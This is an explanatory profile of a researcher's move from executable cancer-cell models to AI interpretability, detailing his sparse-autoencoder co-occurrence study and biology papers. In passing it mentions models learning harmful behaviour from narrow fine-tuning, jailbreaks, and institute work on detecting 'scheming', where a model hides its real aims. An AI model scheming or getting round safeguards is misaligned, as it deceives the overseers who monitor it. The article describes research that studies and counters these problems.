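# Matthew A. Clarke's research career, from cancer modelling to AI safety

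## Clarke's route from cancer research to the UK AI Security Institute

Matthew A. Clarke is a computational biologist who now works on the safety of artificial intelligence. For about ten years he built computer models of the molecular networks inside cancer cells. In 2024 he turned to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He has since published on how these models represent information internally and how further training changes their behaviour. By August 2025 he was a Research Scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and he has kept a visiting post at University College London (UCL).

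Clarke's first AI project was in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour in terms of identifiable parts. A network learns by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, sets the goal of a complete account of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the informal outline of a program.

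His second project is in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, even in untested situations. A capable model can still be misaligned, for instance if it learns harmful behaviour from flawed training examples. Many researchers hope interpretability will help, since someone who understands how a model works might be able to find the misalignment inside it and train against it.

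### Cambridge and University College London

Clarke did his PhD at the University of Cambridge under the computational biologist Jasmin Fisher, with support from a Wellcome Trust programme in mathematical genomics and medicine. In his thesis, *Predictive Computational Modelling of the c-myc Gene Regulatory Network for Combinatorial Treatments*, he modelled how the genes around c-myc, a gene that drives many cancers, interact in breast tumours, and used the model to look for drug combinations. The thesis is by Matthew Alan Clarke, and the same three names appear in the LinkedIn address on Clarke's profile at Manifund, a website where people ask donors to fund projects. This helps confirm that he wrote the thesis, since the name is common.

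He then joined Fisher's lab at the UCL Cancer Institute as a postdoctoral researcher. He says he predicted how tumours become resistant to radiotherapy and which treatments would best suit a particular patient. He gives no years for the post, but the talks he lists with Fisher and others indicate that he was doing this work in 2023: at Clare College, Cambridge, in February, at UCL's child health institute in May and at the Francis Crick Institute in London in June.

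He was well established in the field by then. In *Executable cancer models*, a 2020 article in *Nature Reviews Cancer*, he and his co-authors argued for computer models of a cell that cancer researchers can run and check against experiments. His published projects, listed on the GitHub account MClarke1991, also cover melanoma, blood cancers and drug combinations for COVID-19. By his own count, he had four first-author papers in leading journals when he left for AI.

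### The reason for the move

Clarke's Manifund profile describes his purpose as "Applying experience from mechanistic interpretability of genetic networks to neural networks". He takes the term "mechanistic interpretability" from AI research and applies it to his earlier work on genes, a comparison that is fair up to a point. In his thesis, he modelled a network of genes, simulated a mutation or a drug by changing one part of it, and traced the effect through the rest. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they switch off a component of a language model and observe how its output changes.

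The comparison is weaker at the starting point, because a cancer modeller begins with named genes and proteins and has to find out how they interact, while researchers studying a language model know every connection exactly but lack a list of the meaningful parts. Clarke's first AI project addressed this gap by examining whether the parts that a popular tool picks out are the right ones to study. He also expected each field to benefit the other, and in an autumn 2024 funding proposal he wrote of taking skills from biological networks to AI safety "and vice versa".

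### The PIBBSS fellowship, summer 2024

Clarke entered AI safety through PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship that brings in researchers from other sciences. It pairs each fellow, typically someone with a PhD or more, with a mentor who already works on AI. The third round ran from June to September 2024 at LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London. PIBBSS lists twelve participants, including an assistant professor from Toronto and a journalist.

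Clarke worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with Joseph Bloom as his mentor. An SAE is a small network that learns to represent a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few active units out of many. Researchers call these units latents and would like to interpret each one separately. Clarke studied how often latents fire together and presented his first results on October 11, 2024, in a talk titled *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*.

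PIBBSS judged that his change of field had "high counterfactual value", meaning that he would probably not have made it, or not so soon, without the fellowship. This comes from the organisers' own retrospective, which also invites applicants and funders to get in touch. The dates are consistent with that judgement, since Clarke's listed publications before that summer are all in biology. But they don't show what he would have done otherwise, and his application suggests that he was already interested in AI safety. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post their work, Clarke called PIBBSS "a fantastic experience" and thanked Bloom.

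### Paying for the change of field

After three months Clarke had most of a draft and a list of experiments still to run. In autumn 2024 Clarke, Hardik Bhatnagar and Bloom posted a proposal on Manifund asking for money, "mainly living expenses", so that Clarke and Bhatnagar could finish the study. They offered donors three budgets.

| Budget | Time per person | Two salaries | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
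| Minimum | 1 month | $6,000 | $400 | $6,400 |
| Lean | 1.5 months | $9,000 | $600 | $9,600 |
| Ideal | 2 months | $18,000 | $800 | $18,800 |

The salary was $3,000 per person per month. The largest budget is inconsistent with that rate, because two people for two months would cost $12,000 in salaries and $12,800 in total, while $18,000 would pay them both for three months. The other two budgets are consistent.

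The applicants allowed $50 per person per week for computing, enough to rent an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research, for about 42 hours at $1.19 an hour. Salaries made up about 94 per cent of the minimum budget. For a scientist in Clarke's position, almost all the cost of switching to this kind of research was therefore living expenses while he worked without a job. The salary of $3,000 a month, or $36,000 over a full year, was modest. By comparison, MATS, a mentored research programme in AI alignment, governance and security, offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, housing, meals and travel.

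Bloom promised to meet the two researchers for one to two hours a week, review their work and help with the writing, and the budgets included no pay for his time. He put the chance of substantial technical complications below 20 per cent. The applicants also warned that Clarke and Bhatnagar might leave early because they were applying to MATS and for jobs in AI safety, though the applicants thought this would probably be a good outcome.

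All three had some background in the life sciences. Bhatnagar had spent a year in computational neuroscience, using brain scans to study human vision, and had worked at Microsoft Research on "jailbreaks", tricks that users employ to get round a model's safeguards. He had then joined LASR Labs, another AI safety research programme, where Bloom supervised his work on a different fault in SAEs. Bloom has a double degree in computational biology and statistics from the University of Melbourne. He wrote SAELens, a software package for working with SAEs, and co-founded Decode Research, which builds the interpretability website Neuronpedia.

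Bloom explained in a comment under the proposal why he wanted the study finished. He compared SAEs to a microscope that researchers are still perfecting. They cannot yet always tell whether a pattern they see through it is real structure or something the method itself has produced. Latents that fire together were one such pattern, and he expected the project to examine it directly.

It is unclear whether anyone funded the work. In October 2024, the Manifund listing by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom carried the notice "There are no bids on this project", and Manifund's rule was to return all pledges if a project missed its minimum. The listing still showed no sign of a grant in December 2026. Clarke's Manifund account had a balance of zero, but this is weak evidence because the balance would presumably also be zero if he had withdrawn a grant. The three finished the study, and Clarke posted it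 on LessWrong on December 20, 2024.

### SPAR in spring 2025, and the question of MATS

Clarke then joined SPAR, a part-time programme in which participants do AI safety research under a mentor. SPAR accepts anyone from undergraduates to professionals but expects most mentees to be relatively new to research. Clarke was unusual in already having a decade of research experience.

He worked there on the side effects of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. On his website's project page, *Gradient Routing*, he describes his part as applying gradient routing, a training method that controls where in a network learning takes place, to the problem of models that become broadly harmful after narrow training. He gave a talk on the wider project, *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision*, on May 21, 2025. The write-up, *Selective Generalization*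 (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), followed on July 16 and compared seven ways of preventing such side effects. Clarke shares equal credit for it with Ariana Azarbal, Jorio Cocola and Cailley Factor.

The fifth author, Alex Cloud, was the group's senior member and is not included in the equal-contribution note. He has a PhD in statistics from North Carolina State University and had worked on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial and reward, at Riot Games and Amazon. He was also first author of the paper that introduced gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues). In July 2025, when *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, he was in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. He has since joined the company's alignment staff, according to MATS's *Alex Cloud*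 profile.

Both of these senior colleagues were MATS fellows. Bloom took part in the fifth round under Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and MATS credits Cloud as a fellow on the gradient routing paper. Their fellowships don't show that Clarke followed the same path, even though he was applying in autumn 2024, when MATS also had an application round. Its first deadline was October 6, and the programme was scheduled for January 6 to March 14, 2025, in Berkeley.

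There is evidence that Clarke applied to MATS, but no record that he took part. The MATS alumni page online in November 2026 features Bloom and does not mention Clarke, though this is weak evidence because the page is a selection of testimonials that leaves out most former fellows. Clarke's descriptions of himself are stronger evidence. At different times, he has introduced himself on his website as a research fellow at PIBBSS, a research fellow at SPAR and a research scientist at the Institute. He would have had good reason to name a third fellowship, but he never mentions MATS as a place where he worked.

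### The AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the Institute to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to the Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Clarke's website listed his post there by August 14, 2025, within a month of the SPAR write-up, so he joined by mid-2025. He has not published an exact start date, and his website does not list his team.

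Bloom also works at the Institute, where he is Head of Model Transparency according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* profile. He says his team is concerned with monitoring and auditing AI systems and detecting "scheming", in which a model hides its real aims. This is close to Clarke's interests, and Bloom has advertised for research scientists. Clarke may therefore work for his former mentor, but neither man's public profile mentions this, and Clarke could as well be in another part of the Institute.

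There is also no paper from which to judge Clarke's work at the Institute. His website listed four preprints in March 2026: two AI studies from his PIBBSS and SPAR periods and two on biology. The lack of a paper does not show that he has done little there, since staff also test unreleased models for AI companies and report the findings in the companies' own documents. But the Institute's publications can be credited to him only if they carry his name.

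The two biology papers show that Clarke left his first field gradually. Both date from 2025, after his move into AI, and both have Fisher as the last author. One is about drug combinations for lung cancer. For the other, Clarke and his colleagues developed software that builds cell models automatically. In *Automating Drug Discovery*, he presents this work as a remedy for the slow process of building them by hand.

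## Executable models of cancer cells

A diagram of cell signalling shows which proteins act on which, but not what will happen when a drug blocks one of them, because the effects branch, cancel out and loop back. An executable model adds a rule for each protein, so a computer can work out the consequences. In his main cancer papers, Clarke used a type of executable model called a qualitative network, which his PhD supervisor, Jasmin Fisher, introduced with two colleagues in 2007.

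### How a qualitative network runs

Each variable in the network stands for a gene, a protein or a process such as cell death, and has only a few possible levels. The lung cancer model in *Virtual Tumors Enable Prediction of Personalized Therapeutic Combinations* (Clarke, Barker and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels, where 0 is very low activity, 1 is normal, 2 is raised and 3 is very high. Boolean networks are simpler and have only two levels, on and off. An arrow between two variables shows that one activates or inhibits the other.

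A formula called the target function gives the level that a variable should move towards, depending on the variables that act on it. The default is:

target = average of the activators − average of the inhibitors

Modellers write a different formula where experimental evidence supports one. At each step the computer updates all the variables together, each by at most one level. Because the number of combinations of levels is finite and the rules are deterministic, the network always ends up either in a fixed state or in a repeating cycle. Modellers interpret this outcome, called an attractor, as the cell's long-term behaviour. To simulate a mutation or a drug, they hold a variable constant, for instance at its top level for an overactive gene or at 0 for a protein blocked by a drug.

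In this invented example, levels range from 0 to 2. A growth signal, G, stays at 2. Growth, P, switches on a brake, B, which reduces growth. The target of P is G − B, or 0 if that is negative, and the target of B is P.

| Step | P | B | Target of P | Target of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

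Step 5 is the same as step 1, so the network repeats the cycle (1,0), (2,1), (1,2), (0,1) indefinitely. Growth rises until the brake catches up, and rises again once the brake has fallen. If a drug holds G at 0, the target of P is always 0, so the network settles at (0,0) from any starting point.

With G at 2, the outcome depends on the starting state. Eight of the nine states lead into the cycle, but at (1,1) both variables already equal their targets, so neither changes. BioModelAnalyzer, the software behind Clarke's models, can therefore check every starting state and report the lowest and highest level each variable reaches in the long run. For the lung cancer model, Clarke and his co-authors take the midpoint when these two levels differ. In the illustration, that would give growth a level of 1 with the signal on and 0 with the drug. The midpoint is convenient, but it is the same for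 a cell that stays at 1 and one that swings between 0 and 2.

### Why breast tumours stay mixed

The protein Myc pushes cells to divide, and breast cancers often make too much of it. Cells with high Myc usually stay scattered among cells with less, though they might be expected to take over the tumour. In *Heterogeneity of Myc expression in breast cancer exposes pharmacological vulnerabilities*, Kreuzaler, Clarke and colleagues (2019) asked whether something keeps this mixture stable. Earlier research had shown that high-Myc cells in fruit flies outgrow and kill their neighbours, but also that high Myc makes a cell prone to apoptosis, or programmed cell death.

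Clarke is the second of nine authors. The modelling is close to the subject of his PhD thesis, so it was probably his main contribution.

The group used mice that develop breast tumours because of an overactive Wnt1 gene. They gave some of the tumour cells about six to ten times the normal amount of Myc, in an extra form that stays inactive until the mouse receives the drug tamoxifen. These cells glowed green and the rest red, so the researchers could sort the two kinds and implant them in new mice, separately or together.

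Tumours made only of low-Myc cells had a poor blood supply and large dead areas. When the researchers switched on Myc in tumours made only of high-Myc cells, the tumours became dense and invasive within three days and their blood supply improved. But they grew more slowly, and some shrank. Their cells divided as fast as before, while many more died. Mixed tumours, which started with 20 to 30 per cent high-Myc cells, gained the better blood supply and kept growing, and few cells died where the two kinds intermingled.

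In a longer experiment, the group kept Myc switched on for more than 30 days. Two of the four tumours implanted as high-Myc cells failed to grow. The other two grew, but by then they contained many cells without the extra Myc, apparently descended from a few such cells in the original sample. Four tumours is a small sample, but it is suggestive that both of those that grew had become mixed.

The explanation involves Wnt1, which helps breast cells survive. High Myc shuts down a cell's own supply of Wnt1. When Kreuzaler and colleagues switched on Myc in a separate line of breast cancer cells, many died unless given fluid containing the related protein Wnt3a. In the mixed tumours, high-Myc cells showed the most Wnt activity near the border with low-Myc cells. The low-Myc cells seem to keep their high-Myc neighbours alive and get a better blood supply in return.

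The model helped to uncover this. An early version held Wnt1 constant and predicted more cell division than the researchers saw in high-Myc tumours. They took the mismatch as a sign that something was interrupting Wnt signalling, confirmed it by experiment and corrected the network. They had also noticed earlier, in another study, that high Myc works against Wnt.

### From the model to a drug combination

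Kreuzaler and colleagues built the network from published experiments on breast cancer cells. It covers the signalling around Wnt1, Myc, the growth protein Ras and the tumour suppressor p53, and the response to low oxygen. Its outputs are cell division and apoptosis. The team revised the network until every simulation matched the experiments they had chosen as checks.

They represented a mixed tumour by running the model separately for each kind of cell. For high-Myc cells, they fixed Myc at its maximum and raised Wnt1 to account for the supply from neighbouring cells. They then blocked every major variable, alone and in pairs, and narrowed the results to targets with existing drugs. They also excluded combinations that killed too many simulated healthy cells.

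The model predicted that mixed tumours would resist treatment better than either kind of cell alone, and that most single drugs would work better on one kind than on the other. Far more of the drug pairs looked effective. The best pair for killing cells blocked MEK, an enzyme that relays growth signals, and COX2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. According to the model, blocking MEK alone would mainly kill high-Myc cells, and blocking COX2 as well would extend the effect to low-Myc cells.

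The group tested this pair in mice with mixed tumours, using four or five mice per treatment. Celecoxib, which blocks COX2, slowed the tumours' growth, and PD0325901, which blocks MEK, stopped it. Together they shrank the tumours within days, leaving mostly blood-filled cysts with few cancer cells. Cell death rose most clearly among the high-Myc cells, while division fell most among the low-Myc cells.

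This is good evidence for the one combination, at least over a few days in mice. It is less informative about how often the model is right, because the other combinations the group tried were very similar to that pair. For example, they replaced celecoxib with licofelone, which blocks an additional enzyme, and found no added benefit. A fairer test would include pairs that the model predicted would fail.

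The model also consistently underestimated the drugs' effects, especially on high-Myc cells. Kreuzaler and colleagues suggest this is likely because the model keeps the mixture of cells fixed. In a real tumour, the death of low-Myc cells would also cut off the Wnt1 that keeps high-Myc cells alive.

### The order of mutations

Clarke also used these models to study how a cancer develops. A tumour acquires mutations over time, and five mutations can occur in 120 orders. Some of those orders may be impossible because a mutation that occurs too early would kill the cell.

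In *Using State Space Exploration to Determine How Gene Regulatory Networks Constrain Mutation Order*, Clarke, Woodhouse and three colleagues (2019) developed a way to simulate every order in which mutations could occur. They used binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing huge sets of states, and tried the method on a model of breast cancer that lacks the oestrogen receptor. Some combinations of cancer genes restricted the order of mutations more than others. The effect of overproducing HER2, a growth receptor, depended on which mutations had come before.

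Those results describe a simulated cell, but for myeloproliferative neoplasms, a group of blood cancers, there were also patient data for comparison. Some patients with these cancers have mutations in both JAK2 and TET2. A 2015 clinical study by Ortmann and colleagues found that those who acquired the JAK2 mutation first were younger when they came to the clinic, had a higher risk of blood clots and responded better to the drug ruxolitinib than those who acquired the TET2 mutation first.

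Talarmain, Clarke and colleagues (2022; Clarke is the second of seven authors), in *HOXA9 has the hallmarks of a biological switch*, proposed an explanation based on the gene HOXA9. The gene activates itself, so once its activity is high it tends to stay high. In their qualitative network, which has levels from 0 to 2, the JAK2 mutation raises HOXA9 and the loss of TET2 lowers it. Whichever mutation comes first sets HOXA9's level, and the second can no longer change it. A cell with both mutations therefore has two possible resting states, and the order of the mutations determines which one it reaches. Removing the self-activation from the model partly or wholly eliminated the split between the two states.

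The model matches the 2015 patient data, but this is weak support because the authors used those data to define what it should reproduce. In an independent set of mouse data, HOXA9 did behave like a switch, but in the opposite direction, with JAK2 mutations linked to low HOXA9. The authors' experiment on mouse blood stem cells fitted the model better, but it had only three replicates per condition, and TET2 affected the cells in ways that the authors said needed further study.

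### Models of individual tumours

In their 2020 article *Executable cancer models*, Clarke and Fisher argued that such models could help doctors choose treatments. A doctor may have a patient's genetic profile, tissue samples, scans and protein measurements but no obvious way to combine them. Clarke and Fisher wrote that an executable model can combine these data in a form that both biologists and doctors can interpret. They wanted to extend the models to "avatars", each representing a specific patient's tumour. They acknowledged that the models are still hard to develop and called for closer collaboration between disciplines.

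Clarke came closest to this idea with the lung cancer model. *Predicting Personalised Therapeutic Combinations in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Clarke, Barker and colleagues, 2025), on which he is the first of 14 authors, came out as a preprint in January 2025, and *Cancer Research* published the final version in June 2026. The model has 160 variables and 360 arrows, drawn from 171 papers. To adapt it to a particular cancer cell line, the authors set genes that mutations have made overactive to 3 and genes that mutations have disabled to 0.

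They tuned the model against 69 experimental conditions from a further 26 papers. The tuned model reproduced the direction of change in 91 per cent of comparisons with the data used to tune it.

To test the model on new data, they used CRISPR, a gene-editing method, to switch off genes in six lung cancer cell lines and find which losses made radiation more deadly. Twelve of the genes they found were in the model, and it had correctly predicted nine. They left false alarms out of this score because large CRISPR screens miss some real effects. They had also changed how the model treats mutations in ATM, a DNA repair gene, after seeing the screen's results.

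A smaller follow-up experiment gave a more revealing picture:

- **53BP1:** Switching it off made cancer cells more sensitive to radiation and spared healthy cells, as predicted, which makes it a possible drug target. It worked in two cancer lines where the authors had expected one.
- **ATM:** Switching it off sensitised all the cancer lines, as predicted, but it also sensitised healthy cells, which the model had missed.
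- **MET:** The expected effect on cancer cells did not appear.
- **MYC:** The authors could not test it, because the cells need it to survive.

The predictions fitted better when the authors looked only at deaths from DNA damage.

Clarke and colleagues also simulated about 66,000 treatment combinations, and their predictions correlated with the results of an earlier laboratory screen of drug pairs. Because the model has no continuous doses, it cannot measure synergy in the strict sense, but it can indicate that a pair should work better than either drug alone.

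Finally, they used the model to choose 19 genes that might identify patients who would benefit from radiotherapy, and checked the choice against patient records. They report that the records support it, but some of the survival differences were not statistically significant, possibly because the groups were small.

### Networks built by hand

The main weakness of all these models is that they depend on what other researchers have already studied. For the lung cancer model, the team picked the interactions by hand because they found the existing pathway databases too inaccurate. Where nobody knew how strong an interaction was, they chose the strength that best fitted the experiments. The HOXA9 model combines results from mice and humans because there was too little information to do otherwise.

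Such a network will have many arrows for a well-studied gene but may omit a little-studied one. The CRISPR screen for the lung cancer study covered about 20,000 genes, and a model with 160 variables cannot predict the effects of most of them.

Clarke has tried to automate the building of these models. In the preprint *MAGELLAN* (Clarke, Barker, Sun and colleagues, 2025), he and five co-authors warn that hand-built models can be "over-reliant on study bias". They introduce software that builds a model from pathway data and a list of experimental results. The software uses a graph neural network, a machine-learning method that passes information along the arrows of a network. They used it to build a new breast cancer model and refit the lung cancer model, and found the quality comparable to that of expert-built models.

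Automation can save labour. *Automated model refinement using perturbation-observation pairs* (2025), by another group, describes a program that made greater improvements to a model of plant signalling than two years of manual revision had. Study bias is harder to remove, because MAGELLAN still starts from pathway data, which are unlikely to include interactions that nobody has studied. Clarke and his co-authors hope that large-scale measurements of genes and proteins will help fill these gaps.

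## Sparse autoencoder latents that fire together

Interpretability researchers, unlike cancer modellers, have no ready list of meaningful parts. A language model's neurons are poor candidates because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate these features.

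### How a sparse autoencoder works

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a simple version. Let x be the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer of the model. The SAE computes:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The first line is the encoder. M is a table of learned numbers with one row for each latent, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The output, c, lists the activation of every latent. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds x by multiplying each row of M by its latent's activation and adding up the results. A latent's row is therefore its direction in the model's activation space. Many other SAEs learn a separate table for the decoder.

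Training adjusts M and b to minimise:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant α that the researchers choose. Using many latents at once raises this penalty, so the SAE learns to describe each token with a few.

Researchers hoped they could then interpret the latents one at a time. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe what each latent responds to, then tested how well the description predicted the latent's activation on other text. Latents scored much better than neurons in the early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared by the final layer.

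In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension and cannot be split into parts that vary independently or never occur together. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found that in GPT-2 the days of the week lie in a circle, in calendar order. Months and years also form circles. No single latent describes a circle, so they questioned whether individual latents are the right units for explaining a model.

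### Counting joint firings

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom approached the problem through the latents' activity. If latents are separate units, they should fire independently of each other. The three researchers tested this on existing SAEs for two small language models, OpenAI's GPT2-Small and Google's Gemma-2-2b. For layer 8 of GPT2-Small they had seven SAEs, with widths (numbers of latents) doubling from 768 to 49,152. They proceeded in five steps:

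1. They ran text through the model in batches of 4,096 tokens and recorded which latents were active on each token. For GPT2-Small, they ignored activations of 1.5 or less to reduce noise.
2. They counted how often each pair of latents was active on the same token.
3. They divided each count by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two was active. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity.
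4. They drew a network with latents as points and similarities as links, and removed the weakest links until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents.
5. They collected text that activated a group and plotted its latents' activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

Suppose in one batch of 4,096 tokens, latent A is active on 100 tokens, latent B on 80, and both on 60. At least one is active on 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 tokens, so their similarity is 60/120 = 0.5. If they fired independently, they would fire together on only about 2 tokens (100 × 80/4,096).

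The division in step 3 matters because a few latents are active on very many tokens. A latent active on 4,000 of the 4,096 tokens would fire with B about 78 times by chance, more often than A does, but its similarity to B would be only about 0.02.

For Gemma-2-2b, the researchers also had to exclude special tokens, such as the one marking the start of each text, because many latents fire on it together. The formula for the sparsity penalty does not cap the sum of activations at 1, although their post says the penalty does. The results do not depend on this description.

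According to the post's contributions note, Clarke contributed to every stage of the research and writing, and Bloom supervised and managed the project. They released the code on GitHub and published a web explorer for some of the groups.

### Days, quantities and the word "how"

In layer 0 of GPT2-Small, Clarke and colleagues found a group of eight latents for the days of the week. Seven are "spokes", one for each day, and together they reproduce the ring found by Engels and colleagues. The eighth is a "hub" linked to the others.

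GPT2-Small has different tokens for "Friday" with and without a space before it, and the hub helps distinguish them. On the token with a space, mainly the Friday latent fires. On the token without one, the Friday latent and the hub fire about equally strongly. The text that activates the hub most strongly is mostly about Tuesday, so anyone examining the hub alone would probably take it for a second Tuesday latent. Other groups in this layer have similar hubs, including one that separates "-ise" spellings from "-ize".

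Another group, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. Its hub is active every time, while the spokes distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". Intermediate quantities activate a mixture of spokes. The "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent for "many of", and weaker for "almost all of". Studying these latents as a group adds less to studying them individually, because someone who knew the meanings of the "some of" and "all of" latents could predict the mixtures.

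A group of five latents in layer 8 of GPT2-Small responds to uses of "how". It separates questions ("How did you guys meet?"), degree ("how difficult this issue is") and manner ("how doctors can ethically use"). When the meaning is less clear, as in "how I train you", several latents are active at once. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may represent the model's uncertainty about which meaning applies.

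That interpretation needs a better test. GPT2-Small processes text from left to right, so its activations at "how" depend only on that word and what comes before it. The later words "I train you", which make the example look ambiguous to a human reader, cannot affect them. A fairer test would measure how ambiguous the meaning is given the preceding words alone, and check whether the mixture of latents changes with that ambiguity.

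### What happens in wider autoencoders

The main result is that latents group together less as SAEs get wider. In both models, pairs fired together less often. The groups became smaller and contained a smaller share of the latents, although this share eventually levelled off.

Some of the decline follows from having more latents. The widest SAE for GPT2-Small has 64 times as many latents as the narrowest. If the same number were active on each token, an average latent would fire 64 times less often, and a given pair would coincide by chance 64² = 4,096 times less often. Clarke and colleagues therefore also compared the counts with those expected if latents fired independently. Some pairs still fired together more than expected, but they were less common in wider SAEs. This is better evidence than the shrinking groups. Group sizes are hard to compare across widths because the limit of 200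 latents is 26 per cent of the narrowest SAE and 0.4 per cent of the widest, and because the researchers set a different cut-off for weak links in each SAE.

They suggest that latents may fire together because a small SAE has room only for general latents such as "red" and "circle", and must use both to represent a red circle. A larger SAE can have a single "red circle" latent.

The sparsity penalty favours the combined latent. Suppose "red" and "circle" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and a token contains one unit of each. Two separate latents would each have an activation of 1, so the sum in the penalty would be 2. A single latent pointing midway between them would need an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to give the same reconstruction. The combined latent therefore lowers the penalty by about 30 per cent, provided the SAE has a latent available for it.

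Latents that fire independently in a wide SAE are therefore not necessarily the model's basic parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that latents in larger SAEs are often combinations of simpler ones, which resemble the latents of smaller SAEs. A "red circle" latent can fire independently of its neighbours and still combine "red" and "circle".

Clarke and colleagues conclude that most latents can still be interpreted individually, even within groups. In his October 2024 talk, Clarke had been less optimistic, saying this was true of "only a subset" of the groups. Neither version gives a count, so it is unclear how common exceptions like the weekday hub are.

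The exceptions matter for safety because a researcher who wants to predict and correct dangerous behaviour needs to know every route by which a model can arrive at it. The researcher could miss one of those routes if a latent's meaning changes when other latents fire with it. The three researchers also speculate that latents might fire together when a model is weighing two possible courses of action, but they did not test this.

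### Structure in the model or in the autoencoder

The examples were not a random sample, so they show that meaningful groups exist but not that they are typical. For Gemma-2-2b, the researchers looked through plots of groups with five to seven latents for ones that made sense, and they describe the search for further examples as non-exhaustive. They do not report what fraction of groups had no clear meaning, but they say Gemma's groups were generally harder to interpret than GPT2-Small's.

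Some of the patterns may also come from the SAE. The "of" group appeared in an SAE with about 80 active latents per token. A sparser SAE for the same layer, with about 22, had a similar group with more distinct categories and less blending. The language model was the same, so the degree of blending depends at least partly on how the SAE was trained.

Some groups also have odd gaps. The group for months in GPT2-Small has no latent for May, although the SAE contains one. A group for number words in Gemma-2-2b covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues checked whether their method had missed the "one" latent and found that it rarely fires with the others. They suspect feature absorption, a fault in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for American cities may fail to fire on "New York" because a New York latent fires instead.

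Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe a different fault, which is worst in narrow SAEs. When two features tend to occur together and the SAE has a latent for only one of them, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the other feature into that latent.

They demonstrated this by training a single-latent SAE on data with two features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly. When the second feature could occur only alongside the first, the latent also learned part of the second, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not help. They then trained SAEs of widths from 128 to 65,536 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The mixing was far greater in the narrow SAEs but persisted even in the widest.

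If narrow SAEs mix correlated features, a latent that looks like "red" may already contain some "circle". This would weaken a possible advantage of small SAEs that Clarke and colleagues list, which is that a few simple latents that combine may be easier to interpret than a great many specific ones.

### Causal tests

A group of latents can have a clear meaning even if the model doesn't use it. Researchers usually test for this use by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted, but the co-occurrence study did not include such a test.

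Engels and colleagues did run such a test on their circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. They changed the day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the problems, so that the model could not use information stored elsewhere in it. In early layers, this altered the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. But GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, even though it has the circle too, so the result provides little evidence about whether GPT2-Small uses the weekday group that Clarke and his co-authors found.

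Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, provide stronger evidence that groups of latents can matter. In Gemma 2 2B, they linked latents in neighbouring layers if the latents' activations rose and fell together over a prompt. Some of the groups corresponded to a country, others to a relation such as "capital city". When they switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja".

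Swaps of this kind worked in 96 per cent of cases for facts about countries, 75 per cent for translated words and 48 per cent for changes to verbs. The groups also captured concepts more completely than single latents did. Clarke and colleagues built a different kind of group, linking latents within one layer using a large sample of text, so their weekday and "how" groups still need to be tested separately.

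Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used a method closer to Clarke's on a model that plans a car's path. They linked latents that were active in the same scenes, cut the weak links and obtained four groups. The most active group indicated whether the car's route went straight, left or right with 98.3 per cent accuracy, and the groups also separated slow from fast driving. These results are less impressive than they sound, since the model receives the route and the car's past motion as inputs. The researchers changed the planned path by adjusting latents one at a time, so they did not test the groups causally either.

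### Concepts that need several latents

Later research supports interpreting some latents together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts such as colour, temperature and the year, which form curved shapes in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE and found that all of them spread a curve over many latents, each covering a small stretch of it. In their view, only the whole set of latents has a geometric meaning.

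They also found that joint activity identified these sets more clearly than similarity of direction, the measure Engels and colleagues had used. This supports Clarke's choice of method, although the comparison covered only three concepts, with three latents for each.

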